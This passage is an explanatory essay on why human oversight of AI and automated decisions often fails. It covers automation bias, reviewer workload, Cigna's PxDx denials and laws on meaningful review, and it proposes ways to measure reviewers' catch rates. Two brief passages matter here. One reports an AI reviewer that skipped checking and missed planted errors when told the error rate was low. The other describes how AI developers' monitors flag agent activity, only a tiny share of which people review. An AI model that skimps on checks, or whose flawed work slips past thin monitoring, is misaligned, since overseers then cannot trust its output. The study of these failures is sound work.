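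Reviewers of text can also miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, whether false statements or omissions.

### Overseers of a biased adviser

Bias, unlike a wrong diagnosis, often isn't visible in a single case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would stop a biased system. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,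 and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic AI still changed the outcome, since participants who worked alone favoured women, while those who used it favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

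A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. Reviewers may reject most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. They may also override advice that was fairer than their own judgement. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the JRC, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

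The experiment was simplified. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and earned about €5 on average. But in follow-up interviews, they said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. The bank's loan officers would probably need such guidance too.

### Supervising a coding agent

The most detailed account of how checking fails comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, passing the check but breaking one of the written requirements. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

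They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced where the rest went wrong:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss came after the first stage. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was meant to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Five participants produced evidence like this but didn't realise what it meant.

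Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although part of the difference is presumably the time needed to repair the defect. The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

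### Trust and the expected error rate

A reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to look for them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The most economical checking time is then

*t* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), with *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

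In this formula, *q* is the share of drafts that the reviewer believes are wrong, *c* is the number of minutes lost when an error gets through, and *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair one. If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, so *q*† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer knows it, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. If the reviewer believes the rate is only 1%, they check for 50 seconds and look far more productive on a time sheet, but 8.5% of drafts go out with an error.

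Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked company figures in short briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. The model missed no wrong figures when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed a wrong figure in 9. Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence about people. It also covers only one model, whose prompt stated the cost of each check and each missed error, but it is relevant to companies that use one AI to check another.

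The evidence on people is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when they had seen the agent visibly fail on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Rarity makes reviewers miss errors even when their expectations are accurate. People who search for something that seldom appears tend to overlook it when it does, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this effect among people who label data for AI systems. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. The operator in the earlier vial example has an even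 harder job, because only one in every 37 images shows a defect. As a system improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch.

Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem in that study, and arithmetic shows why. If each of three reviewers independently misses 60% of errors and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%. If one objection is enough to stop an output, the group misses only about 22%, but it also has to handle every false alarm any of them raises.

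Fatigue is a separate problem because attention declines over hours of work regardless of the error rate. These experiments provide little evidence about it. Participants in the coding study fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, so learning outweighed any tiredness over that period. This may not hold for a loan officer in the seventh hour of a shift, and the bank could check by comparing results from the morning and the late afternoon.

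### Seeing the answer first and losing the skill to check it

An AI's suggestion can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, the median share of cancers the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at these cases less often and for less time. Even a sceptical radiologist can't weigh a spot against the AI's opinion without looking at it closely.

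Checking also takes skill. Beginners in the coding study fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that overseers need to know the underlying work. People who delegate that work may forget how to do it. In an interview before the experiment, one participant described their coding skills as "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that automation bias weakens competence by discouraging active reasoning. However, none of these experiments followed reviewers long enough to measure a loss of skill, so the evidence here for skill loss is weaker than the evidence for the effect of seeing the answer first.

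### Thirty-six seconds per output

Even an alert expert needs time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs to review in a given period, *L* is the time a proper review of one output takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. Suppose the bank's model produces 6,000 rankings a week and its loan officers have 60 hours between them to review these. Sixty hours is 3,600 minutes, which leaves 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, for each ranking. If a proper review takes three minutes, the bank needs 300 hours and has a fifth of that.

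The officers can spend three minutes on each of 1,200 files or 36 seconds on each of all 6,000. Suppose 2% of the rankings, or 120, are wrong, and a three-minute review catches 80% of the errors in the files reviewed. A random 1,200 files would contain about 24 errors, of which the officers would catch 19. Lijo's search formula predicts that 36 seconds on every file would catch 28% of all the errors, or about 33. But the formula assumes that useful checking starts at once. If an officer needs the first 30 seconds to open and read the file, only six seconds remain for checking, and the officers would catch seven or eight errors in total. In each of these cases, the officers would miss more than 85 of the 120 errors.

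Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. After promotions that cut the time allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may give only temporary relief. If the total load grows by 30% a year, doubling review time offsets about 2.6 years of growth. Naito's argument about growth applies mainly where anyone can submit material, as with patent applications, and less to a hospital with a fairly stable caseload. A bank that introduces AI agents could also see its load grow, since every approval prompt adds to *V*.

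### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this has reduced over-reliance in earlier research, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

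Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the human reviewer may matter less for accuracy than for over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI outperformed those with conventional resources in either order.

Cited evidence had mixed effects on physicians' decisions in the CORA study. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they accepted the correction 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support CORA, but only 35% of the time if one did. The last two figures come from 25 and 23 decisions, respectively. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

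*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4 or with no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses had a statistically significant effect. The list also seemed to make wrong advice more persuasive. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when the plain diagnosis was wrong.

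Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, though the advantage of showing doctors the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's higher accuracy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

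General training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, although the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether training reduced the damage. Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Participants in the coding study improved after seeing their results from the first three tasks. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. The study had no group without feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

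Warnings have the poorest record. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students saw an AI opinion that contradicted their own diagnosis. They changed 15.9% of diagnoses with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The students rarely took the AI's advice anyway, so there was little for a warning to reduce. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The JRC's participants knew the generic AI was biased and still followed it as often as the fair one. Lijo's AI reviewers, instructed to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified, called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 briefs but then checked nothing. A provider that relies on a warning banner to counter automation bias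 therefore has little evidence that it works.

### When a person and a machine work together

People often do better with AI assistance than alone. In the pathology trial, 477 of 5,264 readings changed from wrong to right with the AI. The Spanish family doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without it.

A physician working with an AI system doesn't necessarily outperform the system alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial by Everett and colleagues also didn't show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. In the CORA study, the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions,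 or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians it assisted, who would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer.

The coding study is a counterexample. The agent alone would have delivered a defect in all 71 silent-defect tasks, and people removed the defect in 28. The study didn't measure how well the same people would have done writing the code themselves.

The CORA figures also show what a good reviewer could add. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 48 of these the physician had initially been right. If the physicians had kept those 48 answers and accepted every correct suggestion, they would have been right 94% of the time, well above what they or CORA achieved alone. But they would have had to recognise when CORA was wrong, and the sources it cited made that harder. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the cases where CORA was wrong, and in 15 of those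 they had judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer.

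## How organisations drift into checkbox approval

The physicians in the CORA study lost nothing by disagreeing with the AI. Someone who reviews outputs for a living may miss a target, have to write an explanation or annoy a manager if they disagree. Signing without examining the case can then be a reasonable response to how the organisation has set up the job, and training the reviewers won't change those incentives.

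### Cigna's batch denials

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that, according to internal records they had seen, the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

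The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had listed which diagnoses it would accept for certain tests and treatments. Software compared bills with the list, and company doctors rejected the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full-time for those two months.

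Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them because an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is probably less than a proper review would have cost. Cigna also expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

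Cigna called the reporters' work "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said that most claims that went through PxDx were paid automatically, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all claims.

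Those points are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, but they are little help in establishing what the doctors did before signing. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter for that either, though it may determine which laws apply.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument, finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, couldn't oversee the algorithm.

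A court at that stage takes the allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened at Cigna. The judge dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills and they offered none to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The California trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

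### Why agreeing is the easier choice

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A scorecard like that makes a careful reviewer look slow. Suppose the bank expects each loan officer to finish 20 files an hour, and that agreeing with the model takes two minutes while overriding it takes ten. An officer who overrides two of the 20 rankings needs 56 minutes, but a third override raises that to 64. The target therefore caps the override rate at 10%, however many rankings are wrong. This can happen even if the bank has met the workload condition and given its officers enough time to read every file.

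High volume can also tempt reviewers to automate the review. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Rules about written reasons also encourage checkbox approval. A bank might ask loan officers to explain each override but not each agreement, because overrides are unusual and the model's validators need the reasons. This makes agreeing with the model less work and safer for the officer. If an officer approves a loan against the model's recommendation and it goes bad, the file contains the officer's name and reasoning, whereas an officer who followed the recommendation can blame the model. McClune argues in an opinion piece that current systems penalise the person who overrides them. The bank could also ask for reasons in a random sample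 of agreements. Asking every time would probably lead officers to paste the same sentence into thousands of files.

Some reviewers have no real power to object. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that the literature often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A company whose procedures are equally vague may end up with a reviewer who can click "reject" but whose contract depends on the sales manager. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff and hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the work better than anyone, but if they keep holding up the software, the company can easily decline to renew their contracts.

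### Passing the duty along

A system's provider can shift the work of oversight to its customers with one sentence in the manual. If the loan-software company writes that "users must verify every ranking", it can cite that instruction when someone complains about a wrong one. The bank can point to the officer who signed, and the officer can point to a target that left no time to verify anything. Each has met a written requirement, but the blame falls on the officer, who has the least influence over the model or the workload.

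Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties has a related fault. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but any such bias occurs at the deployer. The provider controls one cause, the system's design, but not others, such as the overseers' motivation and the organisation around them. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people but doesn't mention the bias. In the loan example, the company could display a warning about over-reliance, but neither its duty nor the bank's would clearly cover the target of 20 files an hour.

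Enforcement is difficult too, because an authority can't prove that an officer relied too heavily on the model without knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act's criteria for classifying a system as high-risk don't include whether its design encourages over-reliance. They ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in its own right instead of only requiring awareness of it, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. Awareness looks like the weakest part of the rule, since warnings achieved little in experiments. The draft oversight standard has a short clause on testing for the bias, which only partly meets their proposal.

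Auditors could notice when a duty has been passed along until nobody performs it. But an auditor can confirm in minutes that a manual, a training certificate and a signature exist, whereas judging whether the signature meant anything takes knowledge of lending and a few days with the files. By then some of the evidence may be gone. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) asked whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen. One reply pointed out that what was on the screen, and whether anyone could still intervene, will be lost unless the system records them at the time. Phiri promotes a commercial-looking framework for such records, but the point doesn't depend on that framework.

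Legislators sometimes require only a document. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Alabama's new law on AI in health insurance requires insurers to certify every year that their AI doesn't discriminate and that someone periodically monitors its accuracy. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a broadly similar certificate five months before the firm's trading collapse.

### What a firm gains from a token reviewer

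Several laws apply strict rules only if no person is properly involved in the decision. A firm can then save money by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Suppose the bank rejects 10,000 loan applicants a year in the UK, where meaningful human involvement would release it from the safeguards for automated decisions:

| Arrangement | Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Openly automated, with review on request | 500 applicants ask, 30 minutes each | 250 |
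| An officer examines every rejection | 10,000 files, 3 minutes each | 500 |
| An officer clicks "confirm" | 10,000 files, 5 seconds each | 14 |

The third arrangement doesn't meet the legal test, but it is by far the cheapest if nobody investigates. It is also the worst for applicants. Under open automation, the 500 who asked would each have received half an hour of a person's attention, but with the token reviewer, the bank tells them that a person has already decided.

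Rules differ in how much a firm can gain this way:

| Rule | What adding a person achieves | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's decision-support exemption | Helps take software out of the device rules | Be able to review the basis of a recommendation |
| Nebraska's health insurance law | AI is no longer the "sole basis" of a denial | Contribute something besides the AI's output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is no longer "solely" automated | Have real influence on the result |
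| California's 2027 rules | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | Understand the output, examine other information and have authority |
| Colorado's hiring rules | Nothing, until the employer rebuts a presumption | Leave evidence of an independent review |
| ESMA's reading of EU trading rules | Nothing, because the trading still counts as algorithmic | Not relevant to the classification |
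| Draft guidelines on the AI Act | Nothing, if the system materially influences the decision | Not relevant to the classification |

The last two rules remove the incentive most completely, because a reviewer's signature doesn't change which rules apply. A firm may still want to spend little on oversight, but it can't use a token reviewer to avoid its other duties. This seems better than defining "meaningful" more precisely, at least where the other duties are worth having. The drawback is that a firm with excellent reviewers must still meet all of those duties.

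American states have tried several approaches to regulating AI in health insurance since the Cigna report. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes Nebraska's "sole basis" rule and a stricter Texas rule that prohibits using AI to make adverse determinations about medical necessity. Indiana applies the "sole basis" wording to downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate. National Law Review reports that Iowa allows AI to do the first review of a treatment request but not to be the sole basis for denying it. Washington goes further and tells reviewers what to evaluate, including the patient's clinical history and the provider's recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

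The rule closest to the Cigna case is the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect in mid-2026. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". The law doesn't mention AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software only matches codes. The word "individually" should also rule out reviewing denials in batches of 50. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a record of what the director read.

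Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state bills he has read require a person to sign off without specifying what that means. States also can't regulate the "self-insured" plans that many employers use. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". That could be true if Cigna's PxDx system isn't AI, but then laws limited to AI wouldn't cover it.

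### The same problem in Medicare

The US government has built a similar conflict into a programme of its own. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the government pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

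If that share were 10%, a clinician who approved a $5,000 procedure that the software had flagged for refusal could cost the company $500. The government also adjusts the payments for quality, which should partly offset this incentive. A regulator looking for checkbox approval should start where the reviewer's employer earns more when the reviewer agrees with the software, although the payment scheme is not evidence that clinicians are signing refusals carelessly.

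### Green's objection and the case for imperfect review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the broadest argument against relying on such reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that can't defend a tool on its merits can promise that a person will check every output. If the tool still causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

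Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review the justification. This would put the burden on the people who choose the tool and set the workload.

One reply to Green is that imperfect review still catches errors, as it did in the coding study. Whether this reply works depends on whether the agency would have used the tool without reviewers. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors without adding any of their own, which leaves 6% of cases wrong. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the reviewers have helped. If it adopted the tool only because reviewers would be there, the fair comparison is with the old process. The reviewed tool is an improvement if staff used to get 8% of cases wrong, but not if they got 5%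 wrong.

The second reply is that human oversight gives people someone to appeal to. Van Terheyden got his money because an outside doctor read his record. But if 5% of those 300,000 denials led to an appeal, as Cigna expected, 285,000 did not. An appeal helps those with the time and confidence to pursue it, and a firm that knows few people will appeal has little reason to make the first decision carefully.

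A human-review requirement can still be useful when a firm ignores it, because people can enforce it. The California patients could challenge the whole PxDx process only because their plans and state law entitled them to a decision by a medical professional. Without that right, they would have had to dispute their bills one at a time.

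## Measuring whether oversight works

Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency can try to show this with a checklist or, as Langer and colleagues propose, by testing how many errors its overseers catch. The checklist is much cheaper, but a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each case could pass it.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist with "yes" on every line looks clear, so the reviewers who provide the least real oversight might never be tested. It would be safer to choose which systems to test by how much harm a missed error could do.

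A test also fits better with what "effective" seems to mean. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues assess it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for a person to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A deployer can test takeover with a drill and error detection by counting the errors caught. To test the combination, it has to compare the reviewed decisions with what the model and the person would each have decided alone.

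### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is the easiest number to collect. Suppose the bank's loan officers review 1,000 rankings, of which 50 are wrong, and override 10. Their catch rate, the share of the 50 errors they caught, could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of the 10 overrides were justified.

A low override rate is a bad sign only if the model's error rate is higher. If a better model had gotten only eight of the 1,000 rankings wrong, the officers might have caught every error with the same 10 overrides.

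In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often operators override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. He argues that operators who never override a machine known to make errors aren't really reviewing its outputs. That is a fair conclusion after thousands of cases, but not after a few dozen. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 40 has a 67% chance of containing no errors, so an officer who approved the whole batch may have checked every file.

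Even an override rate that matches the error rate is weak evidence that oversight works, because the reviewer may be overriding correct outputs and missing wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, sorts a reviewer's decisions into hits (wrong outputs the reviewer catches), misses (wrong outputs that get through), false alarms (correct outputs the reviewer overrides) and correct rejections (correct outputs the reviewer leaves alone). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

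Here is how two officers might handle the same 1,000 rankings:

| | Eager officer | Reluctant officer |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 wrong rankings | 42 (84%) | 25 (50%) |
| Misses | 8 | 25 |
| False alarms, out of 950 correct rankings | 151 (16%) | 22 (2%) |
| Correct rejections | 799 | 928 |
| Override rate | 19.3% | 4.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 159 | 47 |

The last row assumes that officers correct every error they catch, and that each needless override turns a right decision into a wrong one. The reluctant officer's override rate is almost the same as the model's 5% error rate, but the officer misses half of the errors. The eager officer has a much better catch rate but leaves the bank with three times as many wrong decisions as it would have without review. So a catch rate means little unless the bank reports the rate of needless overrides with it.

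The two officers are equally good at telling right rankings from wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the eager officer, *d′* is about 1 − (−1) = 2, and for the reluctant officer it is about 0 − (−2) = 2. They differ only in how much doubt they need before they override. Training in credit analysis might raise *d′*, but it wouldn't necessarily make the reluctant officer less reluctant. If that officer holds back because overrides take ten minutes and need a written explanation, the bank should change those rules instead.

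Which officer does less harm depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless override. If a miss does *k* times as much harm, the eager officer is the better choice when 8*k* + 151 is less than 25*k* + 22, or when *k* is above about 7.6. Missing a cracked vial may well be that harmful, but missing a slightly low loan ranking probably isn't.

### Planting errors and counting what reviewers find

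To calculate a catch rate, the bank has to know which outputs were wrong. It can do this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports have the most experience with this method. Their threat image projection systems insert a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the security screener reports it.

AESIA's guide keeps forced errors out of live operation, but airports plant fake threats during live screening. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake. A bank could also plant errors in live work if its software held every file containing one after the officer's decision, so that no letter went out.

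Suppose the bank plants 60 wrong rankings over several weeks and its ten officers find 48, a catch rate of 80%. For *x* errors found out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives an interval of about 68% to 88%. If the bank had set a minimum of 75%, the officers would have passed, but their true rate could still be below it. It would take about 250 seeded errors to narrow the interval to five points either side.

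Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing oversight designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Small samples make this comparison hard too. If officers found 48 of 60 errors with one screen and 39 of 60 with another, the gap would be 15 percentage points, but two equally good screens would produce a gap that large about once in 15 tests.

The bank also needs files whose rankings it knows are correct. Suppose it includes 240 of these and the officers override 12, or 5%. Even a 5% rate can produce many needless overrides, because correct rankings are far more common than wrong ones in real work. Among 1,000 real rankings with 50 errors, officers with these rates would catch 40 errors and override about 48 correct rankings.

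Airports often can't measure false alarms. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) had only total counts of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke a rule on liquids or electronics. The problem goes back to at least 2000, when *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to compare fake and real threats on all four signal detection outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). One solution is to show screeners complete, prepared images of bags, some with a threat and some known to be harmless.

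### Does the score predict real performance?

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more of the seeded images also found more of the real items. Those whose hit rate on seeded images was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 85%, compared with 79% for an average screener.

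But the screeners did better on the fakes than in the covert tests, so an 80% score on seeded errors doesn't mean that reviewers catch 80% of real ones. This is probably partly because some of the fakes look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 seeded images. The screeners judged that 34% had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying in a tray where anyone would see it. Screeners may then learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, a loan officer could learn to spot planted files by their round incomes.

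Planted errors in text can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI reviewers would find 100 errors that the developers planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the benchmark was useless once AI models tried it. To make harder errors, the developers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. The bank should do the same, for example by removing the page that shows an applicant's second income.

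In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers seed errors in the work of their internal AI agents to test whether staff reviewers catch them. They cite similar tests in airport screening and in American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. They also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

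Their measure counts every planted flaw that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This matters because reviewers may see very little of the work. At Anthropic, according to figures they cite, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of these after automated filtering. Reviewers could catch every problem in those 50 and still barely change the total. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at these companies.

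### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

Seeded errors measure how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the model's own mistakes, the bank needs a blind second review, in which another officer reviews a random sample of finished cases without seeing the model's ranking or the first officer's decision. Most of the sample should come from cases where the first officer agreed with the model, because those cases contain the missed errors.

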